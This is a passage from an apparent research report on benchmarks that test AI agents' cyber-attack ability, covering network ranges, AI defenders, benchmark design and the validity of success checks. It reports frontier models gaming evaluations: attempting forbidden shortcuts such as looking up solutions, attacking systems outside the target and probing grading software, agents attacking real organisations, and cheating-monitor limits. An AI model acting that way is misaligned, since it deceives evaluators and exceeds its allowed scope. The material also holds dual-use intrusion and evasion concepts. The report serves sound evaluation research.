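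Both Astra models have the highest possible success rate on Zero Energy, but they still differ in speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra was almost three times as fast as its predecessor, and its median run cost about 60% less. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute's chief executive had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

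### How Zero Energy differs from a company's network

The institute tested the models without the cyber safeguards that normally make them refuse or limit help with hacking. This is reasonable in a test of ability, because a refusal would hide what a model can do. But the results don't show what a member of the public could achieve with the released version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

Zero Energy's most important omission is a team of defenders. Security software ran automatically on the machines, but no person or AI system investigated its warnings, blocked the agent or changed stolen passwords. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would give a round-the-clock security team plenty of time to notice it. Irregular's results suggest that this omission matters. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on only 52% of tasks that required it to evade detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.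 In finding and exploiting flaws, GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 100%, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model had therefore improved in the skills that Zero Energy tests, but hardly at all in evading detection, which Zero Energy doesn't test.

Some standard protections were also missing or out of date. The institute turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates login secrets in a computer's memory, because it didn't work well on the range's virtual machines. This may have made the attack easier, since agents needed to obtain credentials. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, although the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Many real companies are at least that far behind, so the missing updates make the range less secure but not much less realistic.

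The size of the network could have helped or hindered the agents. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment. An attacker on a larger network has more machines to search, but also more mistakes to exploit. A reused password or an old, unmaintained server can save an attacker hours of original research.

The agents' starting position was better than the institute had intended. A misconfigured router let them fake connections that seemed to come from inside the company. They used these connections to reach protected internal services, including the servers that check logins, without first breaking into any of the company's outward-facing machines, though they still had no passwords. The institute describes this as "assumed compromise", in which the attacker already has a foothold.

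Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra never succeeded against fully hardened targets, while the institute calls Zero Energy hardened and reports complete success. Both can be right because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. A network with an open back door, one important protection switched off and no one monitoring it is easier to attack than its list of security measures suggests. Zero Energy still provides strong evidence that agents can find their own way through a well-designed network from a foothold, but very little evidence about whether they could do so undetected.

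### Decoys and stolen passwords in PostExploitBench

PostExploitBench is the second half of the project that produced WebExploitBench (see Section 4). It has eight ranges with a total of 156 machines, and unlike The Last Ones, it is open for others to download and run. Only 43 of the machines are part of an attack route, and the other 113 (72%) are decoys.

The ranges include problems that an attacker on a single website would rarely meet. Some machines restart regularly, so an agent has to set up a way back in. In some ranges, antivirus software blocks common attack files. In others, an AI agent acts as a defender, monitoring the network and reacting to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins or noisy scans. An attacking agent that searches too aggressively may lose its access.

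An agent shows that it controls a machine by creating a marker file there. Some tasks require the file to be in a folder that only the administrator can use, so the verifier can distinguish full control from partial control. Each attempt had a limit of 500 steps and two hours. The table shows the results for agents that received only the address of the entry point.

| Model | Average success rate per attempt | Success in at least one of three attempts |
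|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 5.7% | 12.2% |

These percentages are consistent with a total of 41 scored targets. If so, GPT-5.5 compromised an average of 13 targets per attempt and 18 in at least one attempt. The results for Claude Opus 4.7 exclude 12 runs in which the model refused to continue for safety reasons, so its score measures its ability when it does not refuse.

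Results differed widely between ranges, which the averages don't show. In some ranges, the best agents compromised almost every machine on the route, while in others they never got past the entry point. The same agent's results could also vary widely between attempts. In one range, GPT-5.5 attacked a vulnerable message server with a ready-made exploit and failed, but in another attempt it wrote its own exploit and succeeded.

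GPT-5.5's 31.7% on PostExploitBench can't be compared directly with its three complete runs in ten on The Last Ones, because PostExploitBench gives credit for each target, while the result on The Last Ones counts only complete takeovers. An agent could control a third of the machines in every range without taking over any range completely.

Liu and colleagues identify two main reasons agents failed. Agents spent many steps on machines with no useful weakness, while an experienced tester would first judge which machines were worth attacking. They also made poor use of what they gained. In one range, the intended route begins with a company wiki. An attacker who searches the wiki finds a password for the company's code repository, where the source code of another application reveals a new flaw. Agents took over the wiki but didn't search it systematically, so they never found the password.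 PentestGPT-V2, a scaffold designed for penetration testing, failed on the same route.

Tests in which agents received hints support this explanation. A map of the network did little to help several agents, because they still had to work out which machines to attack, in what order and how to reach them. When Liu and colleagues also told the agents about specific weaknesses and the locations of leaked passwords, GPT-5.5's average rose to 46.3%. It still missed more than half of the targets, so choosing where to look can't have been its only problem.

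As in Irregular's tests, the agents were better at overcoming automatic blocks than at staying hidden. When antivirus software deleted a malicious file, they could rewrite it and quickly regain control. But they repeatedly set off honeypots, which are fake services meant to expose intruders, and left warnings in the machines' logs.

The benchmark leaves out phishing, cloud accounts and attacks on Windows domains, the groups of centrally managed computers found in most large companies. Zero Energy is built around Windows domains, so the two tests only partly overlap, and a model's score on one is a weak predictor of its score on the other.

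### Ranges with AI defenders

In most ranges, the network changes only when the attacker acts. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) added language-model defenders that could change firewall rules, stop suspicious programs, replace passwords and isolate machines during an attack. They ran the same attacks with and without these defenders to measure the defenders' effect.

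In the most detailed experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 attacked two networks for an hour at a time. The researchers tested three defensive setups: a defender on one machine, a separate defender on every machine, and a single defender controlling all machines.

| Defenders | Flags captured, 6-machine network | Flags captured, 30-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One, on a single machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
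| One on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One, controlling all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

A defender on a single machine made little difference because the attacker went around it. On the small network, the defender secured one web server within five minutes, but a second server had the same flaw. On the large network, nine other web servers had it. The paper's summary says defenders reduced the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%. This range leaves out the single-machine defenders, against which the attacker captured 60% to 70% of the flags.

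The zeros in the last two rows overstate the defenders' success. On the 30-machine network, the defenders set the firewalls to refuse almost all incoming traffic, which made every server unreachable. This stops an attacker, but it would also shut out the company's customers and staff. In one run, a defender locked itself out of the machine it was protecting. Unless a benchmark checks that the websites and databases still work for legitimate users, a defender can score well by switching off the network.

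The defenders also had a large head start. Without any defence, the attacker needed 29 minutes to capture its first flag on the small network and 22 minutes on the large one. On the small network, the defender with control of all machines could close the known weaknesses in about three minutes. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether an agent can secure a network before an attack succeeds. Detecting an intruder who is already inside the network and trying to hide is a different and probably harder task.

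Two larger exercises gave mixed results. In a military scenario, the attacker compromised all 16 machines when it was alone and none when it faced a defender. In a company scenario with a defender, it compromised 45% fewer machines and progressed about a third as fast as it did with no defender. The defenders knew the layout of the network, had the administrators' passwords and got a 30-minute head start. A smaller model with the same advantages noticed the attacker sooner in the company scenario, but it failed to replace the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker compromised 11 of 13 machines, as many as it had with no defender. The researchers have a commercial interest in the approach because they work for the security company Alias Robotics and for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the two larger exercises, but their mixed results are a reason to take the study seriously.

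Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that such ranges will remain difficult because any improvement in AI models will help the defender as well as the attacker. This keeps the ranges useful as exercises for longer but makes their scores harder to interpret. If the attacker and defender improve together, the score may stay the same even though the attacker has become much more capable. To track an attacker's progress, researchers would need to keep the defender fixed, but a fixed defender will eventually become too weak. They could run each new attacker against both the old defender and a new one.

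### Between the web page and the network

Tests of web attacks and tests of network attacks usually stop and start at different places, as the table shows.

| Test | The agent starts with | Success means |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated SQL sites (Section 2) | A vulnerable web page | Reading the flag from the database |
| The Last Ones and Cooling Tower | Access to the internal network | Completing the whole attack |
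| PostExploitBench | The address of an entry point | Controlling the machines on the route |
| Zero Energy, as planned | Outward-facing machines to attack first | Recovering the administrator's password hash |
| Zero Energy, as run | A route to internal services, but no login | The same |

The gap between the first two rows is serious. An SQL injection often lets an attacker read a database without giving control of the machine it runs on, while The Last Ones assumes that the attacker already has access to the internal network. Neither test includes the work of getting from one to the other, which may require cracking a stolen password, finding somewhere to use it, or exploiting another flaw.

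In principle, researchers could combine separate results for the two parts:

$$P(\text{goal}) = P(\text{foothold}) \times P(\text{goal} \mid \text{foothold})$$

The second factor is the chance of reaching the goal once the agent has a foothold. If an agent gains a foothold in half of its attempts and reaches the goal in 60% of those, it succeeds in 30% of its attempts. But this calculation works only if the second test starts from the kind of foothold that agents gain in the first. An agent that has spent most of its budget on the web application and obtained only a few database records is worse off than one that starts on an internal machine with a full budget. Multiplying the results of two unrelated benchmarks would therefore probably overestimate an agent's chance of reaching the goal.

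PostExploitBench comes closer to testing the parts together, because the agent has to break into an entry machine, usually through a web page or another exposed service, before it can move on. Zero Energy was also meant to include this stage, but because of the router error, its published results address the second factor in the formula. They show that the Astra models could reach the goal from a privileged starting point, but not how often they would have reached that point by themselves.

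Thesis9 reports that the institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of Zero Energy, with some agents starting outside the network and others with a foothold inside it. Dividing the success rate from outside by the success rate from a foothold would give a rough estimate of how often agents get in. For example, if a model solved 6 of 12 runs from outside and 12 of 12 from a foothold, breaking in would be the main obstacle, and better protection of the outward-facing web applications could prevent many attacks. If it solved all 12 from both positions, the outer defences would not have stopped it, though they might have slowed it down.

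## What would a realistic benchmark of production web applications include?

A realistic benchmark would hide security flaws in applications with many inputs, several kinds of user and mostly safe code. It would also include sites with no flaws, traffic from other users, and defences that react to an attack. None of the tests in Sections 2 to 5 has all of these properties, and adding them all at once would produce low scores that are hard to explain. One solution is to put the same flaw in several versions of an application, each with one more obstacle than the last.

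### How common SQL injection is

OWASP, a non-profit security organisation, describes SQL injection as low in frequency but high in impact in *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), a ranking that draws on data from more than 2.8 million applications. It describes cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code that runs in another user's browser, as high in frequency but low in impact. Both are injection flaws, a category that fell from third place to fifth. Broken access control, which lets users see or do things they shouldn't, came first.

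However, MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks SQL injection second, up from third a year earlier. The web security writer Helme found 3,758 SQL injections, 7,303 cross-site scripting flaws and 2,190 cases of missing authorisation in the raw data. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025), the data cover 39,080 flaws published between June 2024 and June 2025, so SQL injection accounts for about a tenth of them.

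The two rankings differ because OWASP counts the applications in which testers found a weakness, while MITRE multiplies the number of published flaws of each type by their average severity, after putting both on a common scale. An application with 4,000 instances of a weakness counts only once in OWASP's ranking. The public catalogue often includes flaws in little-used WordPress plug-ins but usually omits flaws in companies' own websites.

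The counts also depend on how much each organisation reports. One company that specialises in WordPress plug-ins registered 7,007 of the record 48,185 flaws published in 2025, as The Stack reports. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, projects 65,632 for 2026, far above an earlier forecast, and attributes almost all of the difference to two organisations that report much more than before. The rise of almost 1,000 SQL injections in MITRE's data in a year (*2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights*, 2025) is therefore weak evidence that websites have become more vulnerable to them.

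Attackers seem to use few of these published flaws. MITRE lists only 4 SQL injections with known attacks, compared with 20 command injections, which let an attacker run operating-system commands. By Helme's counts, that is 0.1% of the SQL injections and 2.7% of the 748 command injections. However, attacks on small sites may go unrecorded, and major software is still at risk. Ullrich (2026) reports in *WordPress Exploitation Underway (CVE-2026-63030)* that attackers were exploiting an SQL injection in the WordPress core in July 2026. By early October, the public record contained 29,727 flaws under MITRE's entry for SQL injection.

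### Finding the input and logging in

A simplified environment has only one input to attack. A typical production application may have a hundred addresses that accept requests and as many as twenty kinds of user, according to longform.social's *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list*, which makes 2,000 combinations of address and user. If each address had three inputs, an agent that tried three escape characters on every input as every kind of user would need 18,000 requests. A short script could send them, but the agent would first have to find the addresses and obtain the accounts.

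A test can reproduce this by giving the agent only the address of the front page and placing the flaw several pages deep (Section 4 describes the effect of depth). The flaw should still be possible to find. Liu and colleagues left out flaws that an outsider could not discover, such as one that requires knowing private names from the source code.

Simplified environments also have no accounts, whereas 24 of the 40 CVE-Bench tasks involve a login page and a separate database. Roles matter because the same request can be harmless from one user and a break-in from another. For example, an accountant may be allowed to open any customer's invoice by changing a number in the address, but if a customer can do the same, the site has an access-control flaw. An agent with only one account may be unable to tell permitted access from a flaw.

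A benchmark could provide two customer accounts and one employee account, let logins expire during the attack, and put at least one flaw on a page that only the employee can open. Its designers also have to decide whether guessing passwords counts. Either choice is reasonable, but the two measure different skills. Zhu and colleagues forbade brute-force guessing and gave administrators and databases random passwords, so agents had to find another way in. WebExploitBench counts guessing and includes six weak passwords among its 110 flaws.

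### Mostly safe code and uninformative replies

Unlike the simulated site in Section 2, a well-written application uses parameterised queries almost everywhere, and its remaining flaws tend to be in places where these are awkward to use. A parameter can stand for a value, such as a surname, but not for the name of a column. If users can choose which column to sort a list by, the developer has to put their choice into the query another way. The safe way is to accept only choices from a fixed list. A developer who pastes the user's text into the query creates a flaw, even if the rest is safe. GCVE, a public database of flaws, describes a critical example from February 2026 in an open-source accounting program.

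To copy this pattern, a test could include one vulnerable sort menu among dozens of inputs that use parameters correctly. The agent would have to recognise safe inputs quickly and move on. Ready-made union-based injections wouldn't work, because SQL doesn't normally allow `UNION` after the sort order. The agent would need a blind injection, such as one that changes the order of the list when a condition is true.

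Filters are another kind of partial protection, and SQIRL's success rate fell by more than half on sites that used them (see Section 2). A benchmark could include filters of increasing strength, from one that removes a single keyword to one that blocks most textbook inputs. The designers would need to carry out a working attack against each filtered version to confirm that they hadn't fixed the flaw by accident. Otherwise, the benchmark might fail an agent for correctly reporting that there is no flaw.

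Replies also need to be more realistic. Erdődi and colleagues' environment sorts every reply into one of three classes, but a production site returns a whole page. Parts of that page may change between identical requests because of advertisements, clocks or stock levels. Some sites display database errors, while others show the same generic message for every fault. In 2025, OWASP added a category for poor handling of errors and other abnormal conditions, which suggests that many developers still get this wrong.

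A test can include three versions of the same flaw: one that shows database errors on the page, one that shows a generic error page, and one that gives no sign except a delay. This difference alone can determine the result, as it did for the scanner Arachni (see Section 3).

### Other flaws, and sites with none

An agent trained only to exploit SQL injection has no reason to look for other weaknesses, but an attacker can use whichever is easiest. In one of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' exercises, an agent took over most of a company network using default settings, reused passwords and the administrators' own tools, without exploiting any software flaw. OWASP now ranks bad configuration second among web risks, up from fifth.

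The right mix of flaws depends on who is using the benchmark. SQL injection makes up 17% of WebExploitBench and about 10% of MITRE's records, while cross-site scripting makes up 13% of the benchmark and 19% of the records. A hospital with its own patient portal and a company that runs a WordPress blog face different risks, and these mixes may not match the risks of either. If a benchmark reports a separate score for each kind of flaw, users can give more weight to the ones that matter to them.

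Some flaws, such as cross-site scripting, can be exploited only when somebody else opens the vulnerable page, so Zhu and colleagues simulate a victim. Twelve of their 40 tasks involve open-source content-management systems. A model trained on such a system's source code may be able to identify its pages and inputs without exploring it. Much production software is private, so a realistic benchmark also needs applications that its designers wrote themselves and never published.

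Sites without a flaw are just as important. Every CTF or CVE-Bench task has a solution, so an agent can safely keep trying, whereas on a real site it has to decide when to stop and what to report. Suppose that a share *s* of sites have a flaw, that the agent reports a flaw on a share *d* of those sites, and that it raises a false alarm on a share *f* of the others. The share of its reports that are correct is

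$$\frac{s\,d}{s\,d+(1-s)\,f}$$

Suppose a hypothetical agent detects 90% of flaws and raises false alarms on 10% of safe sites. If half the sites have a flaw, 90% of its reports are correct, but if only 5% do, 32% are correct. A benchmark in which every site is vulnerable can't show this drop.

The best control is a repaired copy of the same application, as in the SQIRL tests, because an agent can't tell from the copy's appearance that the flaw has been fixed. For published flaws, the developers have often already released a corrected version. That version may still contain other, unknown flaws, so a person has to check unexpected reports before counting them as false.

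### Traffic, delay and defenders

In a simple environment, the agent is the only visitor and every reply arrives immediately. On a busy site, delays can ruin a time-based injection. A 20-character secret takes 140 yes-or-no questions (see Section 1), where a slow reply means yes and a fast one means no. Suppose that half the answers are no, and that each fast reply has a 5% chance of arriving late, as in the Oslo experiment. The chance that the agent reads all 70 of these answers correctly is

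$$0.95^{70} \approx 2.8\%$$

If the agent repeats the question after every slow reply and accepts a yes only when both replies are slow, its chance of success rises to about 84%. This takes about 74 extra requests. Delay therefore tests whether an agent checks surprising evidence and has the budget to do so.

A benchmark can add simulated customers who browse, place orders and change the data during an attack. Designers can give every agent the same conditions by saving the random numbers that control this traffic. They should also distinguish planned disturbances from faults in their own equipment, because those faults can lower a model's average score regardless of its ability. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that eight of ten runs by one model on a commercial training network ended early because of lost connections or frozen tools.

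A benchmark could include defences of several strengths. The mildest would only record suspicious requests, which doesn't hinder the agent but shows researchers when a defender could have noticed it. OWASP warns that good logging has little value if nobody receives an alert, so a stronger defence could block an address after a fixed number of suspicious requests. The strongest would have a person or an AI agent investigate and respond.

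Fixed rules are less realistic than an AI defender, but they make results easier to interpret. In the military exercise described in Section 5, a defender running on Claude Opus 4.6 detected the attacker within 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. A smaller model set its firewall rules on the wrong machine and monitored the wrong part of the network. The attacker still compromised nothing, mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on login attempts, so this defender got the same perfect score as the first.

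Defensive software can also be attacked. In the company exercise, the Opus defender replaced the administrators' passwords but left the default password on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in to that system and found a new administrator password in the commands recorded there. A benchmark that models defences only as a chance of detecting the attacker would miss this kind of mistake.

If defenders can change the site, the benchmark also has to check that customers can still use it (see Section 5). *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025) includes contests in which agents attack other systems while keeping their own services available. Models that answered about 70% of security knowledge questions correctly succeeded in only 20% to 40% of these contests.

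### Consequences beyond a flag

A production database may have hundreds of tables, most of them useless to an attacker, but agents in the simulated environment of Section 2 don't have to search for the valuable one. Even CVE-Bench gives the agent the name of the table to steal, "secret". A more realistic task would be to find something an attacker might want, such as a particular customer's address, without being told where it is stored.

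The same injection can also have different consequences on different sites. One site may let the application's database account read only a product list, while another may let it read every password hash or write files to the server. A benchmark could record how far an agent gets: showing that the flaw exists, reading another customer's data, logging in as an employee, or running commands on the server. The last two lead into the network attacks in Section 5. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding et al., 2026) argues that most security benchmarks omit steps such as combining several exploits and keeping control of compromised machines. More varied goals make success harder to check (see Section 7).

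### One flaw in five versions

Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of attempts in a simple environment and 9% on a realistic site. Any of the differences between the two could cause the drop. To find the cause, researchers can build a small online shop with one SQL injection vulnerability and release it in five versions, where each version after the first adds one property to the previous one. The scores in this table are invented for illustration.

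| Version | New property | Illustrative score | Share of previous score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None: one input, and the page shows the database's answer | 90% | – |
| 2 | The vulnerable input is one of 60, spread over 25 pages | 60% | 67% |
| 3 | A filter removes the usual textbook inputs | 48% | 80% |
| 4 | The page shows no data or errors, so only a blind injection works | 36% | 75% |
| 5 | The site blocks an address after 50 suspicious requests | 9% | 25% |

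The last column is more informative than the drop in percentage points, because an attack has to overcome every obstacle. Having to find the input causes the largest drop, at 30 points, but the agent still keeps two-thirds of its successes. It keeps only a quarter when the site starts blocking it, so its greatest weakness is that it sends too many suspicious requests.

The hidden query, the data, the scaffold and the budget must stay the same across all versions. The designers also need a working attack for every version, and the attack for version 5 must stay below the blocking limit. A repaired copy of each version would reveal false alarms.

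The order of the versions affects the result. For example, blind injections need many requests, so blocking does more harm in version 5 than it would if the page displayed the data. To measure such effects, researchers can add each property to version 1 by itself. Version 2 already does this for the search, so they need only three more versions. Testing every combination of the four properties would take 16 versions.

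The score may also fall because searching 60 inputs uses up steps that the agent could otherwise use for the attack. Researchers can test this by repeating version 2 with twice the step budget, and then with the address of the vulnerable page, much as Liu and colleagues did with their hints. If the address restores the score to about 90% but extra steps don't, the agent is searching badly, and raising the budget further is unlikely to help much.

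Detecting small differences takes many attempts. With 100 independent attempts per version, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 14 points, so it might also explain the fall from 60% to 48%. All of these attempts would also involve one shop, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment with different software and different SQL flaws before drawing conclusions about web applications in general.

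Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used a similar design when they tested the same ranges with and without defenders, but in their military exercise the attacker had much less time in the defended runs. Without defenders, the attacker compromised all 16 machines in about 48 hours over five sessions, but only three of them in the first session, which lasted just over four hours. The two defended runs lasted about seven and five hours, so the fall from 16 machines to none exaggerates the defenders' effect.

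### Keeping the tasks new

A benchmark loses value once its solutions become public. A model may have read them during training, or an agent may look them up during the test. In one run by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, an agent captured 19 of 27 flags, but it had found published solutions online, and the researchers could confirm only 14 as its own work. Blocking internet access prevents such searches, but it doesn't remove what a model learned in training.

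The easiest way to renew tasks is to generate variants of them. A program can rename tables, move the flaw to another page or rewrite the code without changing what it does. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues mention a project by Honarvar and colleagues that generates families of challenges this way. If a model solves the original far more often than its variants, it has probably memorized the solution. Equal success rates don't rule out memorization of the general technique, because renaming a table doesn't create a new kind of problem. ZeroDayBench, which Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also mention, goes further by moving known flaws from production software into new settings.

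Live contests supply tasks that didn't exist when the model was trained, and a project called CTFusion uses them to test agents. However, scores from different contests are hard to compare. If a model solves 60% of the tasks in March and its successor solves 50% in September, the September contest may have been harder. To correct for this, researchers can run both models on the September tasks or compare each model with the human teams in the same contest. Contests also consist mostly of CTF puzzles, which leave out much of what makes production software difficult.

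Unpublished flaws in real software are the strongest test, but they are scarce and usually don't stay secret for long. Researchers should report them to the software's developers, whose fixes may reveal them to everyone. The fixed flaws in WebExploitBench remained useful after they became public because nobody had published attack instructions for them. A benchmark can also publish each flaw's date so that users can exclude models trained after it.

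Training and test tasks should come from different applications. An agent trained on half of the flaws in one application, such as the hotel system in Section 3, and tested on the other half would already have learned the programmers' habits, so its score would be weak evidence of how well it can attack other software. Designers can keep some applications private for a final test and use the published ones for practice.

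Renewing a benchmark's tasks also makes scores from different years harder to compare. Organisers can keep a fixed set of tasks for comparison alongside the changing set, provided that they control the software. Researchers can no longer repeat experiments that depended on Hack The Box's platform for live attack-and-defence contests, because the company closed it.

### What realism costs

Zhu and colleagues report that each flaw in CVE-Bench took 5 to 24 hours of work, so all 40 took between 200 and 960 hours, or 5 to 24 weeks of full-time work for one person. At the same rate, the 110 flaws in WebExploitBench would take 550 to 2,640 hours, and replacing half of a 40-flaw benchmark would take 100 to 480 hours every year. These figures don't include time for simulated customers, defenders or repaired copies.

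Testing takes little time by comparison. At GPT-5.5's average of 28 minutes per attempt on WebExploitBench, 100 attempts at each of the five versions of the shop would take about 233 hours, or about half a day on 20 machines.

Training a small policy is a different matter. Erdődi and colleagues trained their tabular agents for a million episodes each. GPT-5.5's attempts on the PostExploitBench ranges took an average of 85 minutes. If every training episode took that long, the total would be

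$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 \times 85\ \text{minutes}}{525{,}600\ \text{minutes per year}} \approx 162\ \text{machine-years}$$

Training would take 59 days even with 1,000 cyber ranges running at once. On web applications, at 28 minutes per episode, it would take about 53 machine-years. With a simulator that takes 0.05 seconds per episode, it could finish on one machine in 14 hours.

Language models need far fewer attempts because they have already been trained on a lot of text about computers. CTF-Dojo's training set had only 486 successful runs (see Section 1). At 28 minutes each, those would take 227 machine-hours, plus the time for failed attempts. Realistic applications are therefore practical for training language models, but a small policy trained from scratch has to do most of its learning in a simulator.

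### What simple environments are still good for

A fast benchmark lets researchers repeat experiments. If Erdődi and colleagues had relied on a single slow training run, they might have missed the batch size that made training unreliable (Section 2), or blamed reinforcement learning for the problem.

Simple environments also let researchers calculate how well a good strategy would do, which nobody can do for a production application. This makes them better for testing whether a different reward leads agents to gather information more efficiently.

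Researchers can also read a tabular policy's action preferences directly from the table. A language model's written reasoning may be easier to follow, but it isn't a complete record of why the model chose an action.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues object that agents trained on short lists of abstract actions don't transfer to production systems. This is a good reason not to use those agents' scores to predict real attacks. It is a weaker argument against training agents in simulators, since Nguyen's agents transferred to virtual machines once the simulator had the right rules. Simple environments are well suited to comparing learning methods, finding mistakes in training software and teaching students how an attack works.

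Using them as a first test can also save money. An agent that can't exploit a visible flaw in the shop's only input is unlikely to succeed on the four harder versions, so researchers needn't pay to test it on those. If an agent does succeed, its result on version 1 is the baseline for measuring the effect of every other property.

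## How can a benchmark tell a real attack from a shortcut, and be run safely?

To tell a real attack from a shortcut, a benchmark needs a verifier that checks for an effect only the attack could produce, and someone has to review what the agent did. The first version of CVE-Bench lacked such a verifier for some tasks and counted SQL injections as successful even though the database never executed them. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that all five frontier models it examined attempted forbidden shortcuts in some of its cyber tests. That summer, agents being tested also attacked real organisations, and several testers paused part of their work.

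### Four ways to check for success

The simplest verifier compares the agent's answer with the flag. A match doesn't show whether the agent got the flag through the intended SQL injection, from a published solution, or from a file that the test's builders left readable by mistake. Partial progress also earns no credit. An agent that exploits a blind injection but runs out of budget after extracting 15 of the flag's 20 characters scores zero, the same as an agent that never found the flaw.

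A random string planted in the database is a closer test of SQL injection because the agent has to read a particular table to find it. The string must be new for each run, because a fixed one, like those in the first CVE-Bench, could end up in a model's training data. *CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang) replaced the fixed secrets with ones that the containers generate from a seed number. Testers still have to change the seed for each run, since the same seed produces the same secrets. Even a new string doesn't show how the agent reached the table. The agent might have guessed a password and opened the table through an administrator's page, so WebExploitBench also checks the address of the attack. Checking for the string also misses attacks that change data without reading it.

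PostExploitBench checks for a marker file (see Section 5), which proves only that the agent could write to a particular folder. Some web flaws let an attacker save a file on a server but not run commands there, so a verifier that accepts a marker in an ordinary upload folder could wrongly count this as control of the machine. But an agent that steals every customer record on a machine without gaining permission to write files gets no credit.

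The last method is to write a test for one particular effect, such as a new login by the administrator or a front page that no longer loads. This works for attacks that don't reveal a secret, but each test needs its own code, which can contain mistakes. In two CVE-Bench tasks, the original test counted a failed login as a success. Results could also depend on whether the application or the grading program started first.

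The agent must not be able to tamper with the verifier. Liu and colleagues run their verifier separately from the agent and compare each claimed success with evidence from the running target. A verifier that accepts only planned attack paths can also reject real attacks. On Zero Energy, for example, the AI Security Institute found that models used attack paths it hadn't planted.

An unexpected route can therefore still be a real attack. One way to tell is to ask whether the same action would have worked against the production application. A simpler SQL injection in the login form would have worked, so CVE-Bench is right to count it. An agent that reads the answer from the grading software has taken a shortcut, because a real company has no such software. Looking up a published attack is realistic for one-day flaws, since real attackers do it, but it defeats the purpose of a zero-day test.

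### What version 2 of CVE-Bench changed

Zhu and colleagues revised CVE-Bench using the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is for people who build tests for AI agents. The checklist has two main criteria. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task only if it has the skill the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means that the benchmark records a success only if the agent has completed the task.

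A trial run, which the checklist recommends, revealed one problem. An agent based on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model, kept passing a task meant to require building a malicious web server. The goal was to make the vulnerable application contact a forbidden server, but the verifier checked only whether anyone had contacted it, so the agent passed by contacting it directly. In version 2, the forbidden server accepts traffic only from the application. The change affects three tasks and reduced agents' success rates by up to 10%.

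The larger problem concerned time-based SQL injection. The verifier searched the database's log for the command `SLEEP`, which makes the database pause. A command can appear in the log without taking effect, as in this simplified version of Zhu and colleagues' example:

`SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'nobody' AND SLEEP(5)`

If no user is called "nobody", the first condition is false for every row. The database can then skip the second condition, so it never pauses. An attacker measuring the response time would learn nothing, but the verifier recorded a success. Agents now have to extract data from a particular column. This change affected nine tasks and reduced success rates by up to 32.5%.

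These percentages must be either relative reductions or results for the affected tasks alone. They can't be percentage points on the whole benchmark, because nine of the 40 tasks are worth only 22.5 points and three are worth only 7.5, so even an agent that lost every affected task would lose less than the reported amounts. If 32.5% is a relative reduction, a score of 25% would fall to about 17%. If it is the loss on the nine tasks, the overall score would fall by about 7 points.

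Some of the reduction may also come from the task being harder. An agent that really makes the database pause has shown that the flaw exists, but extracting a secret one yes-or-no question at a time takes many more requests. The new rule therefore rejects both false successes and agents that can prove the flaw but can't extract the secret.

In another task, Zhu and colleagues closed a route that let agents open the administrator's page without logging in. They also separated three tasks that used the same version of one application, so an agent could no longer solve all three on the same copy.

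OpenAI's scores of 87% and 90% come from version 1.0 (see Section 4), so they may include some false successes. GPT-4o's results can't be used to work out how many, because a stronger model may solve the same tasks properly. To count them, OpenAI would have to run its models on version 2 or check the old transcripts.

### Forbidden shortcuts in AISI's tests

A better verifier can't anticipate everything an agent might try. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope or against its rules, taken to reach the goal in a way the task shouldn't allow. The definition includes failed attempts and doesn't imply intent to deceive. AISI didn't prompt any of the models to cheat.

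The Decoder gives the rate for each model, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs per model. The run counts below follow from these figures.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | Share of 475 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 7.8% |

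Chance could explain the gaps between neighbouring models, but probably not the gap between the first and the last. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and suggested training methods matter more. Common attempts included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that weren't the target, and probing the test software for the answer.

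AISI used a language model as a monitor to check each run's reasoning and actions for cheating. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on examples that people had identified. Because the monitor may miss some cases, AISI treats the measured cheating rates as lower bounds. For example, if the monitor missed a fifth of cheating runs and raised no false alarms, GPT-5.4's true rate would be 17.6%.

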